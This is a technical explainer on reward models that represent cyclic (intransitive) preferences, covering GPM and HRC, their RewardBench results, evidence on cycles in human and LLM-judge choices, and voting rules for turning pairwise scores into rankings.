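All players share the matrices Σ and Γ. Σ is skew-symmetric, and aᵀΓa works like a scalar reward. Accuracy was only slightly higher than with the Bradley-Terry model, rising from 65.82% to 65.93% on preferences among 100 kinds of sushi and from 53.29% to 53.55% on matches from a fighting game. On all five datasets with results, the gain was smaller than the reported spread of each score.

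Duan and colleagues argue that accuracy is a coarse measure of how well a model captures cycles. In their toy example, a transitive model picks the wrong favourite in two of eight pairings, but its accuracy is only 2.1 points lower because those two pairings account for just 6 of the 96 matches. A model that captures cycles better may therefore gain little accuracy, although a small gain isn't evidence that it captures them better.

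The simplest vector model is the disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues described in 2019. Each player has two numbers, and a player with (u, v) scores uv′ − vu′ against a player with (u′, v′). Bertrand and colleagues proved that a disc game is either transitive throughout or contains a cycle that passes through every player. The game is cyclic if the players' points surround the origin and transitive if they don't. Modeling a mixture of transitive and cyclic behavior requires adding several disc games. Any table of scores for N players is a sum of at most N/2 disc games, and the standard way of splitting the table yields at most one that is transitive.

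### One vector per response

These older models fitted each player's vector to that player's matches, so a new player had no vector. GPM computes the vector from the text, so it can score responses that nobody has compared.

The base language model processes the prompt and one response, and a small output layer turns its final internal state into a vector of 2k numbers. Zhang and colleagues tried vectors of 2, 4, 6 and 8 numbers. GPM rescales each vector to length 1 and treats it as k points in the plane, (p₁, q₁) to (p_k, q_k). A second small layer, the scale gate, uses only the prompt and produces k non-negative weights, λ₁ to λ_k. The score of response y against response y′ is

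s(y, y′) = λ₁(p₁q₁′ − q₁p₁′) + … + λ_k(p_k q_k′ − q_k p_k′)

Each bracket is a disc game. GPM rotates each of y's points by 90 degrees, from (p, q) to (−q, p), using the 2×2 block with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It then takes the inner product with the matching point of y′. Swapping the responses flips the sign of every bracket, so the score is exactly skew-symmetric and a response always ties with itself.

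The gate can weight the k points differently for different prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one point might come to represent helpfulness and another style, but they didn't test what the learned points represent. Since every vector has length 1, no score for a prompt can exceed that prompt's largest λ.

The paper's definition of the score matches the formula above, but its main theorem and its description of the implementation use the opposite sign. Either sign works if it is the same in training and later use, because a network can learn mirror-image vectors. The examples below follow the definition.

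### Three responses on a circle

With k = 1 and λ = 1, every response is a point on a circle, and the score is the sine of the angle from y anticlockwise to y′. A response therefore beats every response less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from it and loses to those on the other side.

If responses A, B and C lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then B is 120 degrees anticlockwise from A, C from B, and A from C. All three scores are sin 120° = 0.866, and σ(0.866) = 0.70, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. Raising λ from 1 to 1.155 increases each score to 1 and each probability to 0.73.

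The loss adds a complication. For a pair with a known winner, GPM minimises

loss = −log σ( s(winner, loser) / β )

with β = 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies the score by ten. Training therefore fits s/β, not s, to the log-odds of the judges' choices. In the circle example, s/β is 8.66, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9998 instead of 0.70. The gate can compensate by learning a smaller λ, but a developer who wants probabilities from a trained GPM should apply the same division before the logistic function.

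### Which preferences the vectors can represent

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the formula. If each response has the vector (r, 1), where r is its reward, the score for two responses with rewards r and r′ is r × 1 − 1 × r′ = r − r′. These points all lie on a horizontal line above the origin, so they can't surround it or form a cycle.

Two numbers per response are enough to represent the preferences among any three responses, provided the vectors can have different lengths. In the earlier example from Bertrand and colleagues, A beats each of B and C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. The vectors (0.068, −0.20) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 2.94) for C give scores of 0.20 for A over B, 0.20 for A over C and 2.94 for B over C, which match those probabilities. A scalar model fitted to the same probabilities ranked B first.

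For N responses, Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of 2N numbers can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of scores S. The proof constructs the vectors directly:

1. Give response i a first half, a_i, with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else.
2. Make its second half, b_i, half of column i of the table, so that entry j of b_i is S(j, i)/2.
3. Pair each entry of the first half with the matching entry of the second half, so the score of i against j is a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j.
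4. The first product picks out entry i of b_j, which is S(i, j)/2. The second picks out entry j of b_i, which is S(j, i)/2, or −S(i, j)/2 by skew-symmetry. Subtracting gives S(i, j).

This construction uses more numbers than necessary. By the disc-game result, vectors of N numbers are enough for N responses, or N − 1 if N is odd, so vectors of eight numbers can represent any preferences among nine responses. The theorem guarantees only that suitable vectors exist, and a network still has to learn to produce them from text.

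The proof also allows vectors of different lengths, whereas the trained GPM gives every vector length 1. The Bradley-Terry vectors (r, 1) differ in length, so a GPM with two numbers per response can only approximate a scalar model. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it could place the three responses 0.1 radians apart and set λ to 10, which gives pairwise scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 1.99 instead of 1, 1 and 2. Adding a second point to each response removes this restriction. The second point can have the form (c, 0), with c chosen to bring the vector up to the common length. It doesn't change any score, because c × 0 − 0 × c′ = 0. The gate can then restore the original scale.

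### The test on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cycles built from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to one prompt that form a cycle when the criterion can vary between pairs. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. They labelled each pair by the criterion used to compare it and made four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each leaving out one criterion.

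GPM predicted every preference correctly on all four datasets, while Bradley-Terry models trained from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. This confirms that GPM can learn cycles in practice as well as in theory.

This result is weak evidence about how the models handle new prompts. The test comparisons were held out from training but came from the same dataset. The models also made 50 passes over the data, so they could easily have memorised a few hundred examples. No annotator expressed these cyclic preferences, and one who weighed honesty and helpfulness together in every comparison might have ranked the same three responses without a cycle.

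### RewardBench and a weak baseline

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection and evaluated them on RewardBench. The table shows the vector size with the best average for each base model:

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2 billion parameters | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
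| GPM, 2 billion, 6 numbers | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
| GPM, 8 billion, 8 numbers | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |

The small model gained 7.44 points and the large one 1.34. Most of the small model's gain came from the two chat sections, where it improved by about 12 points on each. The large model improved on chat but did slightly worse on Safety and Reasoning.

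The researchers also trained versions without the scale gate, without the unit-length rule and without either. These are the RewardBench averages over the four vector sizes:

| Scale gate | Unit length | 2 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 81.0 | 91.7 |
| yes | no | 81.6 | 90.5 |
| no | yes | 80.5 | 90.9 |
| no | no | 81.0 | 91.1 |

Zhang and colleagues write that unit length consistently improves models that have a gate. That holds at all four sizes tested with the large model but at only one of four with the small model. Neither unit length nor the gate clearly matters much. All sixteen versions of the small GPM scored at least 80.18, more than 5 points above the Bradley-Terry model. This could mean that any vector is much better than a single number, or that the Bradley-Terry model had trained unusually badly.

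A later experiment suggests that the original small Bradley-Terry model was badly trained. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained the same kinds of model, starting from the published GPM code. Their small Bradley-Terry model averaged 79.76 on RewardBench, 4.91 points higher than the original, and its Chat score rose from 67.32 to 81.56. The small GPM with two-number vectors hardly changed, from 80.33 to 80.99. GPM's lead on the small model shrank from 7.44 points to 1.23. On the large model, the lead was 0.68 points.

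The scale of the loss may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues divided the score by 0.1 for every model, including the Bradley-Terry one. Zhang and colleagues give a Bradley-Terry loss only in their description of the cycle test, and it has no such division. If they also used that loss for RewardBench, their scalar head started with scores a tenth as large for the same weights and may have learned more slowly in two passes over the data. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

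### Why nothing can beat a whole cycle in two dimensions

Suppose three answers to a prompt form a cycle because each is better in a different way, and a fourth answer is better than all of them. Huang and colleagues also found that a GPM with two-number vectors can't represent these preferences, whatever the lengths of the vectors.

No response can beat every member of a cycle. The proof needs only the rule that a response beats exactly those lying less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from it. If a response D beats every member, they all lie in the half-circle that runs anticlockwise from D. The member furthest anticlockwise then beats none of the others, because each lies less than 180 degrees clockwise from it or at the same angle. But each member of a cycle must beat the next one, so these members can't form a cycle. By the same argument, no response can lose to every member.

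Vectors of four numbers, treated as two points, solve the problem. The first points of the cycle members can lie around a circle, with D's first point at the origin, where it has no effect. The second point can be (1, 0) for every cycle member and (0, −1) for D. The cycle members then tie with one another on the second point, while D beats each of them with a score of 0 × 0 − (−1) × 1 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

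Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed vector size, there is some cycle for which no response can beat every member. Their proof gives each member of the cycle the same coordinates at all k of its points, then shows that no response can beat them all. This rules out one way of embedding the cycle, but the four-number construction embeds a cycle of the same length differently and does allow a response that beats every member.

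A narrower version of the claim is true. A new response can't have a positive score against every member of a cycle if the model matches the cycle's exact scores, each member's scores against the others add up to zero, and the members' vectors span all 2k dimensions. The new response's vector is then a weighted sum of the members' vectors, so its scores against them are the same weighted sum of the members' own scores. This means its scores also add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. These conditions require a cycle of at least 2k + 1 responses, which is three for two-number vectors but nine for eight-number vectors. A GPM with larger vectors would therefore rarely have this limitation when comparing a handful of responses.

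### Adding a scalar head

To remove the limit, Huang and colleagues add a scalar reward to the vector score. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) computes

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + (GPM score of y against y′)

The same language model produces the reward and the vector through separate output layers, so HRC still runs the model only once per response. HRC revives an idea from Duan and colleagues, whose formula also combined an interaction between players with the difference in their individual strengths.

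Suppose A, B and C sit at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, each with a reward of 0, and D has a reward of 2. With λ = 1, the vector score can't fall below −1, so D's total score against each of the others is at least 1. A large enough reward gap always outweighs the vector score. But HRC limits each reward to a fixed range to keep training stable, so the gap can be large enough only if that range is wide enough compared with λ.

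A cyclic term in the score doesn't have to produce a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, work through the case of three items. In terms of rewards, suppose A is α above B, B is α above C, and the cyclic term adds β to the scores of A against B, B against C, and C against A. The scores are then α + β for A against B, α + β for B against C, and 2α − β for A against C. The preferences stay transitive as long as β is less than 2α. With α = β = 1, A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1, so the items still rank A, B, C.

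Huang and colleagues tested the case that motivated HRC by adding to each constructed cycle a fourth response that beats the other three. This gives six pairs, three involving the best response and three within the cycle. During training, accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, the level reached by ranking the best response correctly and guessing within the cycle, and then towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. HRC reached 75% sooner than a GPM with four-number vectors and ended with higher accuracy. The GPM with two-number vectors failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the half-circle proof. The test shows that the scalar head makes a mixed structure easier to learn, but it doesn't show that such structures are common, because these cycles were as artificial as the original ones.

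### Do the two parts separate ranking from cycles?

Huang and colleagues present the reward as the transitive part of the preferences and the vector score as the cyclic part. For a given population of responses, any skew-symmetric score splits into these two parts in exactly one way. A response's transitive part is its average score against the population. The cyclic part is the remainder, which averages to zero for every response.

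HRC's vector score meets that condition if the vectors average to zero, which Huang and colleagues assume. They checked a small trained model with two-number vectors and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). This average has a length of 0.53, which is a large violation on a scale where 0 means the vectors are balanced around the circle and 1 means they are identical. The condition applies to each prompt's responses separately, and averaging across prompts can only reduce the measured imbalance, so the imbalance for a single prompt is, on average, at least as large.

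As a result, the vector score contains some of the ranking, and a developer can't read r alone as a response's overall quality. The split can be repaired after training. If m is the average vector for a prompt, the vector score of y against y′ equals

s(y, m) − s(y′, m) + s(y − m, y′ − m)

where s here stands for the vector score alone. The first two terms are a difference of scalars, so a developer can move them into the reward. The last term uses centred vectors and is purely cyclic. The same identity applies to an ordinary GPM, which therefore already contains a scalar reward even though it has no separate output for one.

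Even a correct split can give a misleading ranking. In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues used a similar split for games, with each player's average score as the transitive part. Bertrand and colleagues objected to this choice and gave a three-player example in which the average score puts B first, as the scalar fit did. HRC can still predict every pair correctly here because the vector score corrects the reward. The error appears only if somebody uses the reward alone to choose the best response.

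### How large the gains are

Huang and colleagues compared the three kinds of model on RewardBench and on its successor, RewardBench 2, where most questions ask the model to find the one good response among four. The table shows the better of two vector sizes for GPM and HRC:

| Benchmark and base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2 billion parameters | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
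| RewardBench, 8 billion | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, 8 billion | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

On RewardBench 2, GPM scores about the same as the Bradley-Terry model. HRC beats the better of the two by 1.23 points with the small base model and 0.85 with the large one. These differences are small for a benchmark with 1,865 questions. The average weights six domains equally, some with fewer than 200 questions, so sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 or 1.3 points. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of that error, but scores also vary between training runs, which the results don't measure.

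Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties domain, where several answers are equally correct and the model has to prefer all of them to the wrong ones. The large HRC scored 74.51% on its 102 questions, one question more than the Bradley-Terry model and the better GPM, which both scored 73.53%.

The paper's ablations also suggest how noisy the scores are. Removing the gate, the limit on rewards or the unit-length rule changed HRC's average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points. The highest score for the large model, 71.25, came from a version of HRC without the unit-length rule. Since removing a supposedly useful component can raise the score by half a point, a lead of 0.85 points is weak evidence for the design.

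HRC beats both alternatives at both vector sizes, with both base models and on both benchmarks, so a small real improvement is more likely than none. HRC also adds almost no computation, since its extra output layers are tiny compared with the language model.

Neither benchmark requires a model to represent cycles, so that ability probably doesn't explain the improvement. HRC may do better because the vectors give the network a second way to fit the data, or because two output layers average out some of each other's errors. Both teams also used their models to train chatbots, with the self-play methods GPO and DSPPO, but those results also depend on the training method. A more direct test would compare HRC with a model that has the same number of outputs but combines them into a single reward. If that model matched HRC on ordinary benchmarks and did worse only on cyclic preferences, that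 would suggest the vectors help by representing cycles, as the theory predicts.

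## How often real preferences form cycles

GPM learned cycles that its developers had built from separate ratings. Whether a preference model needs to learn cycles depends on how often they occur in ordinary data and what causes them. One person can choose inconsistently, a group's majority preferences can be cyclic even when each member is consistent, and an automated judge can produce cycles through noise or bias, but the comparison matrix can look the same in all three cases.

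### Cycles that arise by chance

Even transitive preferences produce some cycles when judges' choices vary. Suppose three responses are equally good, so every comparison is a coin toss. The three pairs have eight possible sets of outcomes, and two of the eight are cycles. Taking the majority of eleven votes per pair doesn't help, because each majority is still a coin toss. The table compares this case with a clear ranking and with a real majority cycle like Condorcet's:

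| True preferences | Chance of a cycle, one vote per pair | Chance of a cycle, majority of 11 votes per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Three equally good responses | 25% | 25% |
| Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0 | 13% | 0.3% |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, each with probability 2/3 | 33% | 68% |

With one vote per pair, a real cycle is hard to tell from one that arises by chance among three equally preferred responses, so a raw count of cycles is little evidence that preferences are cyclic. A sound test is to fit the best transitive model to the data, simulate the same number of votes from it many times, and check whether the real data contain more cycles than the simulations do.

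### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence of cycles in one person's choices is more than fifty years old. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

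Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the bigger prize when the two were neighbours, and the one with the better chance when they were far apart. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern continued. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky's test rejected transitivity for five of them at the 5% level.

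In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and adjusted the applicants' scores for each student. The selected students' choices violated transitivity in 30.7% of triples, compared with 19.9% expected under the best-fitting transitive model.

Tversky chose both the participants and the options to produce cycles, so these figures don't estimate how often people have cyclic preferences. In another group of 36 students, 13 showed the expected pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the chances of winning were further apart.

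Tversky also proved a theorem about people who compare options one feature at a time and add up the advantages. With three or more features, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference in that feature. Someone who gives small differences less than their proportional weight will therefore have a cycle among some set of options. Tversky expected people to compare options this way when they see them side by side, and to score each option as a whole when they see them one at a time. Annotators who compare two responses side by side may therefore be more prone to cycles than those who rate each response alone.

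### Changing preferences that are always consistent

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that results like Tversky's don't show that anybody had cyclic preferences. They describe a professor who always picks the nearest of three meeting places, but who teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. She has a consistent ranking each day, but across the three days her choices form a cycle in which she picks each place over the next two thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's example with three days in place of three groups of people.

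They propose a stricter test. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so if every choice comes from some ranking, however often the ranking changes,

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

The professor's probabilities add up to exactly 2. A cycle with three probabilities of 0.73 adds up to 2.19, so no mixture of rankings can produce it.

For Tversky's first participant, the sum for gambles a, c and e is 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15. With 20 choices per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 0.17, so the excess over 2 could easily be chance. The sixth participant's sum for the same gambles is 2.35, more than two standard errors above the limit of 2. This is stronger evidence, but picking the most extreme of many cases exaggerates it.

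Regenwetter and colleagues applied the full version of this test to 107 datasets that pooled choices from many people. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. They also cite a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, who corrected an error in Tversky's significance test and found only one participant's violation still significant. A Bayesian reanalysis from 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it didn't consider mixtures of rankings.

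This critique supports the view that people's preferences are consistent, but it doesn't support the Bradley-Terry model. Data such as the professor's choices can pass the test and still contain a majority cycle, which a scalar reward model can't represent.

Later experiments disagree about whether individuals' preferences form cycles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, returned to Tversky's question because the original analysis hadn't allowed for different participants having different true rankings. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any rule of the kind Tversky had in mind, in which small differences on the most important feature don't count. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on the same principle as intransitive dice and found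 that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after considering noisy transitive explanations. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, still treat separating cyclic preferences from noise as a problem to solve. Specially built options can probably lead some people into cycles, but this doesn't establish how often cycles occur in everyday choices.

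### People judging language-model responses

There is little evidence on how often human judgments of language-model responses form cycles. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, too few for a cycle. Rankings such as those collected for InstructGPT cover more responses, but a ranking can't record a cycle in one person's preferences.

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) give an indirect estimate in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, to train a separate scalar reward model for each attribute. For each prompt, they then compared every pair among 20 responses by majority vote of the five models. The resulting preferences contained a cycle for 57% of prompts.

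That figure seems high partly because 20 responses contain 1,140 triples, any of which could form a cycle. About 77% of prompts had fewer than ten cycles of any length, so less than 1% of their triples were cyclic. Each voter had a single score per response, so its own preferences were transitive and all the cycles came from combining the votes. The researchers gave the attributes equal weight and counted shorter, simpler responses as better on two of them. The reward models picked the right response in only 59% to 78% of validation pairs. A person weighing all five qualities at once might not have produced the same cycles.

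### Language-model judges

Automated judges are easier to study because researchers can ask them to compare every pair. Xu and colleagues took three language models at a time and had a judge compare their answers to about 800 instructions. The judge saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which the three verdicts were non-transitive, with and without a rule that treats probabilities between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties:

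| Models A, B and C | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well ahead of B, B well ahead of C | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| A well ahead, B and C similar | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| A and B similar, C well behind | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All three similar | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

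The tie rule makes a large difference because it counts patterns that aren't cycles as non-transitive. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.52, and A beats C with probability 0.54. These numbers fit the Bradley-Terry model, but under the rule they become two ties and a win, which counts as non-transitive.

With the tie rule, GPT-3.5-Turbo has several times as many violations as the stronger judge, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the weaker judge is less transitive. Without the rule, both judges average about 1.3%. They suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo's remaining verdicts followed fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly transitive, so a low rate of cycles doesn't show good judgment.

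They also measured how far each probability was from the one the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the other two pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26 and GPT-4-Turbo between 0.11 and 0.14. However, the printed formula averages the differences over separate calls instead of combining the two orders first, so position bias probably inflates the scores. Both judges date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

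Judging each pair in both orders helped GPT-4-Turbo least with the three similar models, where it removed only 17% of the non-transitive verdicts, counted with the tie rule. On 217 instructions in that group, each pair had the same winner in both orders, and only one of those instructions had non-transitive verdicts. Of the roughly 590 other instructions, 22 did, counted without the tie rule. Cycles occurred almost entirely where changing the order could change a verdict. This doesn't prove that position bias caused them, because close comparisons are prone to both cycles and position bias.

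Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before its verdict made its choices more consistent when the order of the two responses was swapped, but raised the number of instructions with non-transitive preferences from 23 to 47. When the researchers averaged the verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models. One cycle appeared when they used a single call per comparison and chose the order at random.

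The cycle rates without ties also limit how much accuracy a joint model could gain. If 2.86% of triples are cyclic and the best ranking gets one of the three pairs wrong in each, a separate ranking for each triple can still match about 99% of the judge's verdicts. Representing the cycles would add at most one percentage point of accuracy on this data, although it could improve the predicted probabilities more.

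### Several rankings inside one model

Like the professor's choices, a language model's changing answers could come from several consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers varied the prompt wording and the order of the items, and sampled each comparison repeatedly.

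They first tested whether a single ranking with noise could explain the answers. They measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, which sets a minimum probability for A beating C when A usually beats B and B usually beats C. To allow for sampling noise, they fitted a curve that predicts each probability from the gap between two items' average win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfalls exceeded the simulated ones for every model and task, even with the prompt wording and order held fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 to 0.092 in probability. The test is approximate because it uses average win rates in place of the items' unknown scores.

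Violations of strong stochastic transitivity are much more common than cycles. In Singh and Davidov's three-item example, the cyclic part of the scores has to be four times as large to create a cycle as to violate strong stochastic transitivity.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings. For each answer, the language model is assumed to draw ranking k with probability π_k, then either toss a coin, with probability α_k, or follow that ranking's scores θ:

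P(i ≻ j) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) ]

The researchers summarised each fit by an effective number of rankings, which is 2 for two equally common rankings. On the car dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Values near 5 are uncertain, because the method recovered up to four rankings well from synthetic data but did worse with five.

The prediction test held out all comparisons of some pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. The mixture was tested only against single-ranking models, so the results don't show that it predicts better than a model that represents cycles directly, such as GPM.

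The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. The method found only one ranking in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, yet all eight had failed the test for strong stochastic transitivity, which a single noisy Bradley-Terry ranking always satisfies. One of the eight, OLMo 3 7B's answers about half-lives, had an excess of 0.077, among the largest in the study, so something other than a mixture of rankings must have caused it.

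### Preference, disagreement or error

A joint model trained on cyclic labels learns to predict those labels, whatever produced them. The second and third possible sources are easy to separate in the city task because it has a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common ranking. A preference model that accurately reproduced those choices would be learning the judge's mistakes about Denver.

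In the car dilemmas, which have no such answer, the mixture can reflect real disagreement. When fitted to human choices, it gave 59% of the weight to a ranking that protected children and pregnant women, and 26% to one that favoured law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. A joint model would learn only the combined probabilities, not which view a particular user shares.

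People may not want a model to preserve even the cycles in their own choices. None of the participants in Tversky's second experiment had noticed their own cycles. One said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", then called the rule behind the cycle a reasonable way to choose.

Developers can investigate a cycle by asking the same annotators to compare each pair of the three responses several times, in both orders. If the cycle disappears with more votes, it was probably noise. If it remains in the pooled data but not in any annotator's own choices, it reflects disagreement between annotators. A cycle is the best candidate for a cyclic preference if it persists within one annotator's choices and the three preference probabilities around it add up to clearly more than 2.

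## Turning pairwise scores into a ranking

Cycles aren't the only obstacle to picking the best response. Two sensible rules can choose different winners from the same comparison matrix even when its verdicts form a perfect ranking. Suppose a joint model compares four responses and gives these preference scores, where each entry is the score of the row's response against the column's:

| | A | B | C | D | Wins | Total |
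|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.8 |
| C | −0.2 | −2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.7 |
| D | −0.2 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.7 |

Suppose a model compares four responses, A, B, C and D. A beats each of the others with probability 0.55. B loses to A but beats C and D with probability 0.88 each. The verdicts give the order A, B, C, D, with no cycle. Counting wins ranks A first, but adding up each response's win probabilities ranks B first.

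### Counting wins and adding margins

PairRanker can use either rule. As before, f(i, j) is the raw score when response i comes first. MaxWins gives response i a point for each positive score when i comes first and for each negative score when i comes second. MaxLogits adds up the margins instead:

MaxLogits(i) = Σ_j [ f(i, j) − f(j, i) ]

If swapping two responses only flips the sign of the score, both rules count every pair twice. This doubles the wins and totals in the table but doesn't change the ranking.

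Both rules resemble older rules from voting theory. Copeland's rule ranks candidates by wins minus losses. Without ties, this gives the same order as MaxWins, because every comparison a response doesn't win is a loss. *Joint Consistency* (2026), a paper on choosing among a language model's candidate answers, uses Copeland's rule as a baseline and notes that the rule discards the size of each preference.

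Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's total by the number of voters gives the sum of its preference probabilities against its rivals. MaxLogits is a Borda count with log-odds in place of probabilities. In the example, the probabilities add up to 1.65 for A, 2.21 for B, 1.19 for C and 0.95 for D, so the ordinary Borda count also picks B.

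Now suppose C beats A by 0.2 instead of losing by 0.2. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so these three form a cycle. Each has two wins, so MaxWins can't separate them. A's total falls to 0.2 and C's rises to −1.3, but B's is still 3.8, so MaxLogits still picks B.

### Condorcet winners and Kemeny's rule

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a direct comparison. Response A is the Condorcet winner in the first matrix, but the second matrix has none. MaxWins always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, because no other response can have N − 1 wins. MaxLogits and the Borda count may pick a different response, as the first matrix shows.

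Kemeny's rule picks the order that conflicts least with the comparisons. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) describes a version that uses margins. It adds up the margins of the comparisons each possible order contradicts, then picks the order with the smallest sum. In the first matrix, the order A, B, C, D contradicts no comparisons, so A wins. In the second, A, B, C, D contradicts only C's win over A, and B, C, A, D contradicts only A's win over B. Both orders have the smallest sum, 0.2, so A and B tie for first place.

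Computing a ranking with Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, and there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for it. An exhaustive search checks 24 orders for four responses, about 3.6 million for ten and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. A computer can easily handle ten, so the hardness matters little for small best-of-N selections.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists two rules that take less computation and also pick the Condorcet winner when there is one. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Ranked Pairs accepts pairwise wins from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In the second matrix, both rules leave A and B tied, so a developer needs another tie-break rule or a random choice. Some game-theoretic training methods choose at random on purpose.

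The Kemeny and Borda orders can differ a great deal. Jiang, Lim and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin that limits the disagreement only for the first and last items. The Borda order always places the first item in the Kemeny order above the last, and the same holds with the two rules exchanged.

### Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the matrix

A developer can also use the logistic loss to fit one reward per response to the matrix. For the first matrix, this gives rewards of 0.79 for B, 0.16 for A, −0.34 for C and −0.61 for D. These rewards put B first and imply that A beats B with probability 0.35, compared with 0.55 in the matrix.

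When the matrix is complete and equally weighted, the fitted rewards rank responses by average win rate, which is the Borda order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for a version of the loss with a small penalty on large rewards. Similarly, a fit to win-loss verdicts gives the MaxWins order, because the fitted rewards depend only on how many wins each response has. Reversing the cycle among A, B and C in the second matrix would leave each response's number of wins, and therefore its reward, unchanged.

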